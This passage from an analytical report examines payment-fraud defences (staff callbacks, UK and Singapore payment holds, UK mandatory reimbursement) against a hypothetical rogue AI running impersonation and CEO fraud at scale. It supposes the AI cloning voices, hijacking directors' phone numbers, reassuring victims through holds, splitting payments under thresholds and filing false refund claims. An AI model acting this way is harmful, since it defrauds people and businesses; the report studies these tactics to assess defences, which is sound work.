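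This overstates the danger in one respect, because the AI would need enough receiving accounts for 100 payments, and banks would notice some of those accounts. Some companies would also be easier to deceive than others. If most never skipped the call and a few usually skipped it, the AI would first have to find those few.

Companies can reduce the exceptions to their payment procedures. U.S. Bank's *Fight the battle against payments fraud* recommends strong controls and keeping employees up to date on payment fraud. Executives could also make clear that nobody will get into trouble for checking a request, whoever seems to have sent it. AFP recommends standard turnaround times for payments, so that an urgent request stands out and gets more scrutiny. A stricter option is payment software that will not release money to a new account until a second person has phoned the requester and recorded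 the call, so that the clerk cannot make an exception. The check would have to apply to the chairman too, because in many companies nobody would have stopped people as senior as the Fideuram chairman and head of finance. The company would also have to accept that some genuine urgent payments will be late.

A rogue AI might respond by ringing a mobile network's customer service to move the director's number to a phone it controls, or by ringing the importer's help desk to get into the directory. These calls are also impersonation frauds, so the people who answer them need to verify the caller's identity. A company's callback is therefore only as reliable as the identity checks at its phone provider, which the company does not control.

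### Testing whether staff make the call

Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails, and 84% in the AFP survey retrain or reprimand employees who repeatedly fail these tests or open phishing emails. Companies could test callbacks similarly. With a director's consent, a tester would clone the director's voice, ring the payments team with an urgent request, and record whether anyone dialled the number on file before the payment would have gone out.

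Tests that could separate the two views would have to vary who calls and how often. One group of staff might get a single call from a person, and another several calls over a few months from an AI that adjusts its story after each failure. If the second group skipped the callback no more often than the first, that would be good evidence for the hardening view's claim that a procedure can work just as well against a persistent attacker. If staff skipped it more often with each attempt, the human-paced view would be right about callbacks, the defence that looks most secure against AI.

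Many tests would be needed. If nobody skips the call in 300 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and at that rate the AI in the invented example would still make a substantial profit. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,400 would take about 4,200 tests with no failures. Few companies could run that many, so a trade body or regulator would have to pool results from several companies.

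Companies could also compare their payment records with their phone records to count how many new or changed accounts received money without a prior call to the number on file. This would be cheaper than testing staff and would cover days without tests, though it would not show how staff behave under pressure.

Bank supervisors could ask for such counts. In July 2026 the European Central Bank, which directly supervises Intesa Sanpaolo and the euro area's other large banks, sent banks a request about AI-enabled threats. Fideuram could check its own files to see whether its rules required anyone to call Messina before the first €4.98 million left, and whether anyone did.

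## Payment delays and an attacker whose time is cheap

When staff skip the callback, the bank can still hold the payment. Banks and governments in several countries have introduced longer holds since 2023, although ordinary payments have meanwhile become almost instant.

### The holds now in force

In Britain, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally give a bank until the end of the next business day to get a customer's payment to the receiving bank. An amendment in force since 30 October 2024 gives the bank longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the order through fraud or dishonesty. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It may then hold the payment only for as long as it needs to question the payer or a third party, and never past the end of the fourth business day after the order arrived.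 Unless another law forbids it, the bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to provide.

The bank could therefore hold the furniture importer's Friday payment until the end of the following Thursday. But the importer may have opted out of this protection. Small and medium-sized businesses can do so if their bank agrees, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the British government's impact assessments.

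In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payment firms, set out how banks should use their power to delay payments. A bank needs an objective factual basis for its suspicion, and an unusual payment is only a reason to start asking questions. The draft guidance listed warning signs, but the FCA dropped the list after firms objected that it would soon be out of date and would push them into delaying any payment that matched it.

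Banks are also allowed to use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying. Firms had asked the FCA to confirm this, because a customer who still trusts the fraudster can make a refused payment through another bank. The government's press release, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, described the aim as breaking the fraudsters' "spell". If the bank is still suspicious after four days but has found nothing more, the amendment gives it no new right to refuse the payment.

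Singapore's major retail banks use a fixed numerical test as well as their own judgement of what is suspicious. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* page says that since 15 October 2025 they have held or rejected transfers once more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 has left an account within 24 hours. That threshold is about US$38,700, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. The hold lasts 24 hours, and customers cannot opt out. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank notifies the customer and that the payment goes through automatically unless the customer cancels it. The banks' association called the pause a "cognitive break", according to finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards* (2025).

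Singapore has two other delays. A 12-hour cooling-off period begins when somebody activates a new digital security token, which is meant to stop a thief who has stolen a customer's login from using it at once. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 2025, police can also order banks to restrict the account of a person they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times. These orders are a last resort for when nobody has managed to convince the victim that they are being scammed.

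Australian banks delay payments mainly under their own commitments. In June 2023, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would hold some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges for 24 hours. In the Scam-Safe Accord that November, the country's banks promised more warnings and payment delays.

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 leaves banks much less room to delay payments. A bank must deliver an instant payment in euros within ten seconds, at any hour, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such payments. These banks must also check the payee's name before the customer authorises the transfer. In ten seconds, software can score a payment for fraud risk and refuse it, but bank staff can't phone the customer. Customers can still choose a slower transfer, though a fraudster would ask them for an instant one.

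Britain's Faster Payments system is nearly as quick, and the amendment creates an exception to it. The exception does not seem to have deterred people from using the system, as Frontier Economics found that the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the year from October 2024.

### What holds have achieved so far

The British government has forecast the effects of the longer hold but has not measured them. Its impact assessment put the net benefit at £87.7 million, nearly all of it from refunds that payment firms would no longer have to make. The figure depended heavily on how many payments would raise a fraud alert, which the Treasury estimated at between 2.7 million and 16.4 million, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the plan for monitoring the results as weak.

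In June 2026 an MP asked how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted with it. The Treasury's Economic Secretary replied in a written answer, *Payments* (Blake, 2026), that the Treasury discusses the policy with the FCA but "does not collect data on it". Blake gave the same reply to a question about how effective the power had been.

The closest thing to a measured effect is Frontier Economics' estimate that APP fraud over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or about £6.1 million a month, after October 2024. Frontier used monthly losses from 19 firms that handle 95% of these payments, and counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months were comparable with older ones. Its regression compared the year from October 2024 with April to December 2023, treated the nine months in between as a transition, and allowed for the peak in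 fraud every summer. Moving the start of the transition by three months either way changed the estimate to between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month.

This before-and-after comparison had no control group, because the rules changed for every firm at about the same time. It also can't separate the effect of holds from that of reimbursement, since firms gained the power to hold payments 23 days after the duty to refund victims began. Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments, but they had also changed their warnings, monitoring and staffing. None of the firms supplied comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. Holds alone could therefore have had a large effect or almost none.

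UK Finance (2026) disputes that there was a fall, because counting scams by the date of payment misses many romance and investment scams that victims have yet to recognise. It says romance scam victims can make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being scammed. A victim who has not recognised the scam after nine payments may not recognise it during a four-day hold on the tenth.

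Holds also delay honest customers, and the harm this does is hard to measure too. Firms told Frontier Economics that delaying business customers' payments could disrupt payroll, supply chains or property purchases, though the Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays. In Singapore, even transfers to a customer's own account at another bank can trigger the hold, because banks cannot verify who owns an account elsewhere. Fintech News Singapore reports that this prompted letters of complaint to *The Straits Times*.

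### The two effects of a delay

A payment hold takes up the attacker's labour and gives the victim, a relative or the bank time to discover the fraud. The wait is little burden to an attacker with labour to spare, but the fraud may still be discovered unless the attacker can also make that less likely.

Two formulas make it possible to separate these effects. The first, which queueing theorists call Little's law, concerns workload:

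cases in progress = completion rate × duration

A worker who can handle 10 victims at once, with each case open for 5 days, finishes 10 ÷ 5 = 2 cases a day. The second formula gives the share of frauds that nobody has discovered by the end of a hold:

share surviving = e^(−rate × delay)

Here e is about 2.718, and the rate is the chance of discovery per day, which the formula assumes is constant during the hold. With a rate of 0.25 and a delay of 4 days, the share surviving is e^(−1), or 37%. A rougher calculation, with a 25% chance of discovery once each day, gives 0.75^4, or 32%. The formula gives a slightly higher figure because it spreads the chance evenly through the day.

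The numbers in the example below are invented. The 4-day hold makes each case last 9 days, so the human worker finishes 10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.11 cases a day. An AI that can add parallel cases freely keeps 18 open and still finishes 2 a day. The last row assumes the AI also halves the discovery rate, to 0.125, by reassuring the victim.

| | Cases finished per day | Share surviving the hold | Thefts per day | Fall in thefts |
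|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human worker, no hold | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 | |
| Human worker, 4-day hold | 1.11 | 37% | 0.41 | 80% |
| AI, 4-day hold | 2.00 | 37% | 0.74 | 63% |
| AI that reassures the victim, 4-day hold | 2.00 | 61% | 1.21 | 39% |

The human-paced view is partly right here, because the hold hinders the AI less than it hinders the worker. But the hold still stops most of the AI's thefts if the AI can't affect discovery. Lost labour alone would cut the worker's thefts by 44%, while discovery alone would cut them by 63%. So even against a human, the hold in this example works mainly by giving people time to discover the fraud.

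The worker's disadvantage is probably smaller in practice, because a victim who is waiting for a payment to clear may need only an occasional message. If each case took a quarter of the usual attention during the hold, the worker would finish 1.67 cases a day and lose 69%, close to the AI's 63%. A few more victims waiting for their banks would have added little work for Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who said he chatted with more than 100 people at once.

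The attacker's skill at reassuring victims therefore matters more than the number of cases it can run. AI agents can sustain a week of friendly conversation with people who think they are human, but no one has tested whether they can keep someone convinced while a bank warns them of possible fraud. The halved rate in the table is a guess. More contact could also backfire, since every message could include something the victim can check.

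### Why a gang might give up and an AI might not

Discovery during a hold can also make fraud unprofitable for a gang but not for an AI. In the earlier invented example of CEO fraud, an attempt earned £2,800 on average and cost the gang £2,000 or the AI £20. If only 37% of the frauds remain undiscovered during a hold, average income falls to about £1,030. The gang then loses nearly £1,000 per attempt, even if keeping the clerk calm takes no work, while the AI still makes about £1,010.

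To take as much money as it did before the hold, the AI would need about 2.7 times as many attempts. It might not find enough victims and receiving accounts for that, but the hold doesn't make them harder to find.

A longer delay would help if the discovery rate really stayed constant. These are the shares of frauds that would survive holds of different lengths, on the same assumptions:

| Length of hold | Discovery rate 0.25 a day | Discovery rate 0.125 a day |
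|---|---|---|
| 1 day, as in Singapore | 78% | 88% |
| 4 days, roughly the British maximum | 37% | 61% |
| 30 days, a first police order in Singapore | under 0.1% | 2% |

The discovery rate is unlikely to be constant, because some people are much harder to persuade than others. Suppose half of the victims discover the fraud at a rate of 0.5 a day and the other half never do. The average rate at the start is still 0.25 a day, but 57% of the frauds remain undiscovered after four days, and extending the delay to a month would only reduce that to 50%. Singapore's police orders are for people in the second group, who may never change their minds, so the orders have to work by blocking the payment.

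A hold also affects only payments that a bank's software flags. If the software caught half of frauds, the AI in the first example would lose 32% of its takings instead of 63%. One large British bank told Frontier Economics that in 2025, after years of investment, it detected 53% of scam payments by value before they completed.

Attackers can try to stay out of the flagged half. Some firms reported that, after they tightened controls on large payments, fraudsters told victims to make several smaller ones. The average number of payments per scam rose from 1.7 to 2 in July 2025. The same tactic could get around Singapore's fixed test. A victim who sent slightly less than half the balance each day would lose about three-quarters of it in two days without reaching the threshold. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account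 draining* (2025) warns customers that banks' other checks may also lead to a hold. But spreading payments over more days takes up a human scammer's time, while it would be almost no burden to an AI.

An attacker may even learn from a payment delay, because British banks must give the customer reasons for it, and a victim who trusts the fraudster will probably pass them on. An AI could use them to coach the next victim. The reasons are still worth giving, because they may make an honest customer reconsider.

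### Reviewers work at human speed too

Discovering fraud during a British payment hold depends largely on the bank's staff. Stakeholders told Frontier Economics that talking directly to customers is often the most effective way to change their minds. A single case can require several calls by experienced staff, some of them hours long, and some customers still refuse to believe that they are victims. One supplier of fraud-detection technology described a fundamental constraint: "There are only so many customers you can interact with."

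The bank that detected 53% of scam value had spent £3.6 million to increase its fraud prevention capacity by 42%, through extra and more senior staff. Another firm invested in sending more alerts to its investigators. Weekly alerts rose by 207%, and the value of fraud it prevented rose by 193%. These nearly proportional increases suggest that the firm had been limited by how many alerts it could handle, and that many catchable frauds had been going through.

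Suppose an attacker increases the number of frauds faster than a bank can hire reviewers. The bank in this example has 40 reviewers who each work 7.5 hours a day, or 300 hours in total. They take cases in random order, spending 15 minutes to clear an honest payment and two hours to deal with a deceived customer.

| | Normal day | Ten times as many frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments flagged | 980 | 980 |
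| Frauds flagged | 20 | 200 |
| Review hours needed | 285 | 645 |
| Review hours available | 300 | 300 |
| Honest payments nobody reviews | 0 | 524 |
| Frauds nobody reviews | 0 | 107 |

The number of alerts rises by 18%, but the work more than doubles because the frauds take much longer to review. The bank must then either release or keep holding the payments it hasn't reviewed. If it releases them, 107 frauds go through, more than five times as many as it used to see in a day. If it keeps holding them, 524 more honest customers join the queue every day, and about 2,100 are waiting after four business days. Under British rules, the bank must then start releasing or refusing the oldest payments, even if no one has reviewed them.

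Reviewers could do better than checking payments in random order by starting with the largest or most suspicious ones. Most honest customers would then have to wait, and small frauds would be the most likely to get through. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention was already "almost non-existent" for single low-value payments, because alerts on them could overwhelm its staff or inconvenience too many legitimate customers.

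A gang that works at human speed is less likely to cause such a surge because it has to recruit people first, so the bank can plan its staffing from last year's fraud figures. An attacker with cheap labour might increase its attempts tenfold in a week, if it had enough accounts to receive the money. This could swamp the reviewers even if the attacker didn't intend it, and several gangs using AI could together produce the same surge.

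### Automating the defence

Banks can automate too, and some of their automated defences need no reviewers. One British firm added an indicator to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, along with new rules for detecting bank impersonation. Reports of that type of scam fell by more than 70%. We can't tell from the firm's own figures how much of the fall came from the indicator, but it works equally well however many calls an attacker makes. Another bank upgraded an outside supplier's scoring model in October 2025 and detected about 55% more fraud by value than in the previous month.

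Better scoring also reduces the queue. In the example above, 245 of the 285 hours on a normal day go on honest payments. If software could correctly clear half of those payments, the bank would free about 120 hours, though handling the surge would still take far more hours than the bank had.

The other response is to hold payments by default. Singapore uses a numerical test, so nobody at the bank has to decide which payments to hold, and holding ten times as many is no harder. Honest customers have to wait too, and the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) told them to expect this. But the money goes through after 24 hours unless somebody cancels, so the system depends largely on the customer noticing the fraud, which a patient, reassuring attacker would try hardest to prevent.

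A bank could refuse payments by default instead. Singapore's banks may already reject a transfer, and the customer can make it again after verifying it with the bank. Fintech News Singapore lists branches, cash machines and contact centres as ways to verify urgent transactions. Refusing by default is safer against a surge, because a payment that nobody has reviewed is not sent. However, a coached victim could still verify the payment, and the queue would move to the branch or the phone line.

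British banks cannot apply the four-day hold to every large payment to a new account, because each delay needs reasonable grounds for suspicion and must last no longer than necessary. They can hold a payment that merely looks unusual only until the ordinary deadline, the end of the next business day. Regulators could relax these rules if fraud surged, but more honest customers would then have to wait.

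Banks might also have an AI phone the customers whose payments they hold. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give money, so a bank might be able to use it to persuade customers not to pay a scammer. But customers couldn't easily tell such a call from a scam. They would have to hang up and ring the bank's published number, and the bank would need an automated line to answer those calls, or customers would have to queue.

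Automation at the receiving bank could help too. In the Fideuram theft, the Portuguese bank that warned Fideuram had already received some of the money. When the sending bank holds a payment, the receiving bank can't see it or raise an alarm unless the sending bank shares the details. The FCA encourages banks to share them but doesn't require it, and firms told the regulator that they had no common system for doing so when a customer submits a payment.

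### Measuring discovery during a hold

The missing figure is how quickly people discover fraud while a payment is on hold. For each held payment that turned out to be fraudulent, a bank could record when the hold began, when the fraud was discovered, and whether the victim, a relative, a reviewer or another bank discovered it. The share of frauds still undiscovered after each day would show whether discovery slows as a hold goes on, and so whether longer holds are worth the inconvenience.

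Estimating the daily rate at which frauds fail during a hold wouldn't require much data. If the rate were 0.25, about 37% of frauds would survive a four-day hold, and if it were 0.125, about 61% would. Researchers could easily tell these rates apart with a few hundred cases. British victims made about 34,700 scam payments a month in the year after October 2024, so there are enough cases to study.

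A bigger difficulty is that a fraud that survives the hold enters the records only if the victim later reports it. In a survey for the Payment Systems Regulator that Frontier Economics analysed, only 51% of victims had tried to get their money back. Suppose 61 frauds in 100 survived the hold and victims reported half of those. The bank would record about 30 surviving frauds and 39 discovered ones, and would calculate a daily discovery rate of about 0.21 instead of the true 0.125. Researchers could correct for this by surveying a sample of customers whose payments the bank had held and then released, although customers who still believed the scam would give the wrong answer.

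Knowing who discovers the frauds would help predict the effect of more attacks. If reviewers discover most of them, the discovery rate should fall when alerts exceed the reviewers' capacity. If victims and relatives do, the number of attacks should matter much less. Banks could check this in existing records by comparing busy days with quiet ones. They could also run a drill, adding simulated alerts to the queue and timing how long real customers wait for a call.

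Singapore's threshold offers a cleaner way to measure how holds affect losses. A customer with S$49,000 in an account differs little from one with S$51,000, but the numerical test protects only the second. If people just above the line lost noticeably less to scams than people just below it, the hold would be the likely reason. The comparison would need to exclude people who had moved money to stay under the limit, and it would be less reliable if scammers learned to prefer victims below the limit.

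These records would not show directly how a rogue AI would fare, but some would contain conversations that AI had conducted for a gang. If those scams were discovered during holds about as often as scams run by people, that would support the hardening view. A much lower rate would mean that the attacker's patience had weakened the hold. Some firms asked the FCA in 2024 to make banks report their delays by payment channel. Such a report could include when each fraud was discovered and who discovered it.

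## Mandatory reimbursement and what banks did in response

Until October 2024, many British payment firms had little financial reason to pay for fraud reviewers, scoring software or long phone calls with deceived customers, because the customers bore most of the loss. The reimbursement rule that took effect that month is therefore a useful test of whether liability makes banks adapt.

### Who pays for a refund

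Britain started with a voluntary code. From May 2019, banks that signed it promised to refund victims of APP fraud unless an exception applied, for instance if the customer had ignored warnings. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant payments, but signatories applied it differently and most other firms refunded little. The bank that sent the money generally bore the cost, and the firm that held the fraudster's account paid nothing.

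The rule of 7 October 2024 made refunds compulsory for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England introduced a similar rule for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments. Frontier Economics describes how a claim proceeds:

1. The victim reports the scam to the firm that sent the payment, which must notify the receiving firm within two hours.
2. The sending firm has five business days to decide. It can stop the clock while it waits for information, but must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day.
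3. If the claim qualifies, the sending firm refunds up to £85,000 and may keep back an excess of up to £100.
4. The receiving firm pays the sending firm its half.

The rule protects individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same firm, and payments to the victim's own account at another firm unless somebody else controlled that account. Disputes over poor goods or unfinished work don't count as scams.

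A firm can also refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent about one of four duties. Customers must consider clear warnings, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions, and either tell the police or let the firm do so. Firms cannot apply this standard of caution, or the excess, to people whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

The cap affects few people, since more than 99% of eligible claims are below £85,000. The time limit may affect more. Customers must report within 13 months of their last payment to the fraudster, but figures from Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, suggest that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them.

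### Why a receiving firm would now look for mules

An invented example shows what the equal split changes. Suppose mule accounts at a payment app receive £4 million a year from scams that the rule covers, and every victim claims. New monitoring software would cost the app £600,000 a year and block half of that money.

| | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds owed without the software | £0 | £2 million |
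| Refunds owed with the software | £0 | £1 million |
| Saving on refunds | £0 | £1 million |
| Cost of the software | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Net effect of buying it | £600,000 loss | £400,000 gain |

The software stops the same amount of fraud in both columns, but the app profits from buying it only under the rule. If only half of victims claimed reimbursement, as the regulator's survey suggests, the software would save the app £500,000 and no longer pay for itself.

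The split has the opposite effect on a sending bank that already refunded its customers in full. Such a bank used to save £1 for every £1 of fraud it prevented. It now saves 50p, and the receiving firm saves the other 50p. Frontier Economics acknowledges that the rule could weaken these banks' incentive to stop outgoing fraud, even as it strengthens their incentive to stop incoming fraud.

### What the evaluation compared

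Frontier Economics had no control group, so it set out the chain of effects it would expect if the rule worked, from refund costs to better controls to less fraud. It then checked each link against several kinds of evidence: monthly records from 23 payment firms, 15 replies to a voluntary survey, 25 interviews, and a poll of 1,509 members of the public. This approach, called contribution analysis, can show whether an explanation fits the evidence, but it cannot measure precisely how much of a change the rule caused.

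These were the main results before and after the rule.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams over Faster Payments | 2023 level | about 21% lower (£73 million a year) |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Lost to scams per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded, all firms | 54% | 65% |
| Share refunded, firms that followed the code | 64% | 73% |
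| Share refunded, other firms | 16% | 35% |

Firms paid about the same total in refunds as before, because the fall in fraud saved roughly as much as the £39 million a year that higher refund rates added. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. That estimate is rough, because firms often couldn't separate spending due to the rule from spending they had planned anyway. When a firm gave no split, the evaluators attributed 50% of the spending to the rule in the low estimate and 80% in the high one.

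Subtracting these costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. That benefit could disappear if the rule pushed some fraud into payments it doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The best evidence that the rule contributed is that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates, which had the most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud in 2023 cut them by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. Outgoing fraud shows a similar pattern. Rates fell by 43% to 88% at the five firms where they were highest, while results at the five where they were lowest ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

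Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the rule. A firm with a very high fraud rate in the 2023 data may have had an unusually bad year, perhaps because a gang had found a weakness in its checks, and its rate would then tend to fall anyway.

Besides the new power to hold payments, another complication is the name check, Confirmation of Payee. The largest banks introduced it from 2020, and the regulator extended it to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. Many of these later firms had probably stayed outside the voluntary code, and firms outside the code tended to have the highest fraud rates.

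The evidence on incoming fraud is more persuasive, because the rule created a new cost there for every firm. The value of incoming fraud, relative to payments received, fell at all eight non-signatory firms with usable data and at nine of the 11 firms that had followed the code. The number of scam payments fell at only four of those 11.

### What firms say they changed

One firm that had not signed the code told Frontier Economics that its expected losses could have risen from a small sum to £15 million or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of every control related to APP fraud. The firm then built new machine-learning models and a way to hold and release suspicious payments, monitored incoming money more closely, and made its name-check messages clearer. It called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment".

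The firm's actual losses were about half of the forecast, although the number of payments grew significantly. This fits the claim that the controls worked, but the firm made the forecast itself, and an overly pessimistic forecast would give the same result.

By contrast, a large bank that had followed the code said the rule didn't change its plans for outgoing payments, which already included a new detection model and a specialist review team. The equal split had more effect on how it dealt with mule accounts. It gave staff who wanted better monitoring of incoming payments "more ammunition from a business case perspective", and the bank installed a new detection system. Without the split, the bank said, it might have addressed mule accounts eventually but would not have made major changes during another large programme.

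The changes that firms described match their incentives. Firms that had followed the code mostly described improving existing systems, while smaller firms outside it were more likely to describe building new ones. Six of the 12 firms that had not signed the code reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of the other 11.

A weakness of the interviews is that payment firms want the regulator to believe that the rule is expensive and that they were protecting customers before anyone forced them to. But the firms also admitted to financial motives, which are less flattering than a wish to protect customers, and this makes both claims more believable.

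### Why UK Finance's figures rise

UK Finance reported that consumers' losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud over domestic Faster Payments rose 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. It counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figures might include an investment scam from early 2024.

Late investment scams explain only part of the difference. Even without them, UK Finance's figure for claims in the second half of 2025 was 21% higher than two years earlier. Frontier Economics sorted its own records by claim date and found a 20% rise, though it had to estimate the last three months of 2025. The evaluators reasonably conclude that the two datasets are consistent, but this shows only that they contain similar claims, not whether fraud fell by 21%.

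The evaluation's figures depend partly on how quickly victims report. Its six-month reporting window captured 80% of the value reported for the 2023 period. If criminals moved towards slower scams after the rule, the window would miss more of the later losses. A drop from 80% to 63% in the share reported within six months would cut the figures by 21% even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Nobody yet knows whether the share changed, because some victims of 2025 scams may still believe their investments are real.

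The number of scam payments had been low, but it rose from April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, more than in any month of 2023. The increase came mainly from low-value purchase scams, where the goods never arrive, and from advance fee scams, where victims pay upfront for a job or a larger sum that doesn't exist. Splitting payments to avoid checks also added to the count.

The evaluation may underestimate the rule's effect. It uses 2023 as the baseline for what would have happened without the rule, but online payments were growing and AI tools were improving. If fraud would otherwise have increased, the rule prevented more than £73 million a year. The evaluators think this is likely but could not estimate how much more.

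The fall is clearest for impersonation fraud, which made up 28% of APP losses in April 2023 and has since dropped noticeably in value. However, British losses to people posing as police or bank staff had been falling since 2021, three years before the reimbursement rule took effect.

### The regulator's latest figures

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) publishes a dashboard of closed claims, which it last updated on 30 July with data to the end of March 2026. In the rule's first 18 months, customers made about 438,300 claims and firms judged 301,500 of them eligible. Victims received £316 million, or 88% of the value of eligible claims.

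This 88% is consistent with the evaluation's 65%, which also counts losses that the rule excludes. For a victim who doesn't know whether the rule covers their payment, 65% is the more useful figure. It is an overall figure, and individual firms refunded anywhere from 21% to 94% of confirmed losses, although some of that range reflects how they record claims.

Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total since the rule began, but this does not necessarily mean that fraud is growing. The rule covers only payments made since 7 October 2024, and victims have 13 months to claim, so the pool of possible claims kept growing until about November 2025. The number of eligible claims has been fairly steady since then, which suggests that covered fraud is no longer falling much.

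In its response to the evaluation, the Payment Systems Regulator said that fraud losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". The evaluators were less certain, concluding that the rule was a key driver but that they couldn't be definitive about the size of its effect.

The roadmap from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, with changes to follow within six months. The consultation will cover claims that firms cannot resolve within 35 business days, guidance on the standard of caution, and "returns from investment", which probably means the small payouts that fake schemes make to win a victim's trust. The regulator wants to collect annual data on which platforms and services fraudsters use to reach victims. It is also considering whether to do anything about the 13-month limit.

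### Careless customers and false claims

There is little sign so far that people have become less careful because somebody else pays, as critics of the rule feared. According to the dashboard, firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, though some firms argue that this rate is low only because gross negligence is hard to prove. In January 2025 only 24% of people knew the rule existed, so most people could not have become less careful because of it.

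False claims could matter more for an AI attacker. Somebody who controls both the paying and receiving accounts can send money from one to the other, report a scam, and collect a refund while keeping the original sum. A rogue AI could try this without deceiving any member of the public, but it would need accounts that passed KYC checks, and each claim would draw attention to the receiving account.

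Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, but suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. The whole increase was at medium-sized and large firms that had not signed the code. One firm told Frontier Economics that a customer's first false claim was very likely to succeed, because the deadlines left little time to investigate.

### Who bears the loss in other countries

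Other governments have mostly been less willing to make banks refund payments that customers sent themselves.

| Place | Refund for a deceived customer who sent the payment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, for consumers and very small organisations, up to £85,000 | Sending and receiving firms, equally |
| EU (provisionally agreed rules) | If the fraudster posed as the customer's bank, or the payment firm lacked proper fraud controls | The customer's payment firm, which may recover money from an online platform that left reported fraud in place |
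| Singapore | No, because the scheme covers phishing thefts | The bank or phone company if it neglected a listed duty, otherwise the victim |
| Australia | Only if a firm broke its duties | The bank, phone company or online platform at fault |
| United States | Generally not | The customer |

EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Because of its long transition period, European banks were still working under older rules at the end of 2026. Those rules require refunds for unauthorised payments but usually not for authorised ones. The new regulation's duty to refund victims of bank impersonation would not have helped the furniture importer, because the caller posed as a director.

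Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, uses a checklist of duties to decide who pays for a phishing theft. A bank that neglected a duty, such as the 12-hour cooling-off period for a new security token, pays the whole loss. If the bank did everything required but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 lets the government place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Each industry's duties start only after the government designates that industry.

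In the United States, a federal rule, Regulation E, requires banks to refund consumers for unauthorised transfers. It generally doesn't cover payments that consumers were tricked into sending, though the payment network Zelle has required its banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams since 2023.

Under a checklist, a bank that has met its duties owes nothing when criminals use a method the list doesn't mention, so it can wait for the regulator to update the list. A British bank has a reason to respond sooner, because it pays from the first successful claim, even if it couldn't have foreseen the fraud.

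The British rule is also narrower because only payment firms bear the cost of reimbursement. According to figures the regulator published in 2024, 31% of APP fraud by value starts with a phone call or text and 30% on an online platform. Telecoms and technology companies could block some cloned voices or fake adverts before a bank is involved, but the rule gives them no financial reason to do so.

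### Would liability prepare banks for an AI attacker?

A refund costs a bank the same whether the caller was a person, a gang using cloning software or an AI acting alone. Banks therefore have a reason to adapt to whatever is causing claims, and they don't have to predict which kind of attacker will come next. This is the most persuasive part of the hardening view, and it is supported by the changes at firms that had never paid refunds before.

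The evaluation cannot show that the incentive works against AI. Its data don't record whether a scam used AI, and it mentions AI mainly as a reason why fraud might have grown without the rule. Its results come from a period when people still did most of the work in scams, so they are all consistent with the human-paced view.

The rule also lets firms leave small losses uncovered. A firm that applies the full £100 excess pays nothing when a customer loses £90. Firms that had not signed the code applied an excess in 93% of cases, and firms that had followed it did so in 53%. An AI might run thousands of £90 scams even if each one took hours, which a human scammer wouldn't spend on so little money.

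Slightly larger frauds may not be worth a bank's attention either. In the earlier invented example, a bank's staff needed 285 hours to review 1,000 alerts that included 20 frauds, which costs £8,550 at £30 an hour. If the reviewers persuade 12 of the 20 victims not to pay, a bank that pays refunds in full breaks even when the average fraud is about £710. A bank that pays half of each refund breaks even at about £1,425. The average scam payment after October 2024 was £749. Better software would reduce the cost of reviews, but under the equal split the sending bank would still save only half of each refund it prevents.

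British banks don't have to refund larger companies, such as the furniture importer, for CEO fraud, so these thefts add nothing to the banks' refund bills. The importer may still benefit from monitoring that its bank bought for other customers, particularly if the firm receiving the payment has become better at finding mules.

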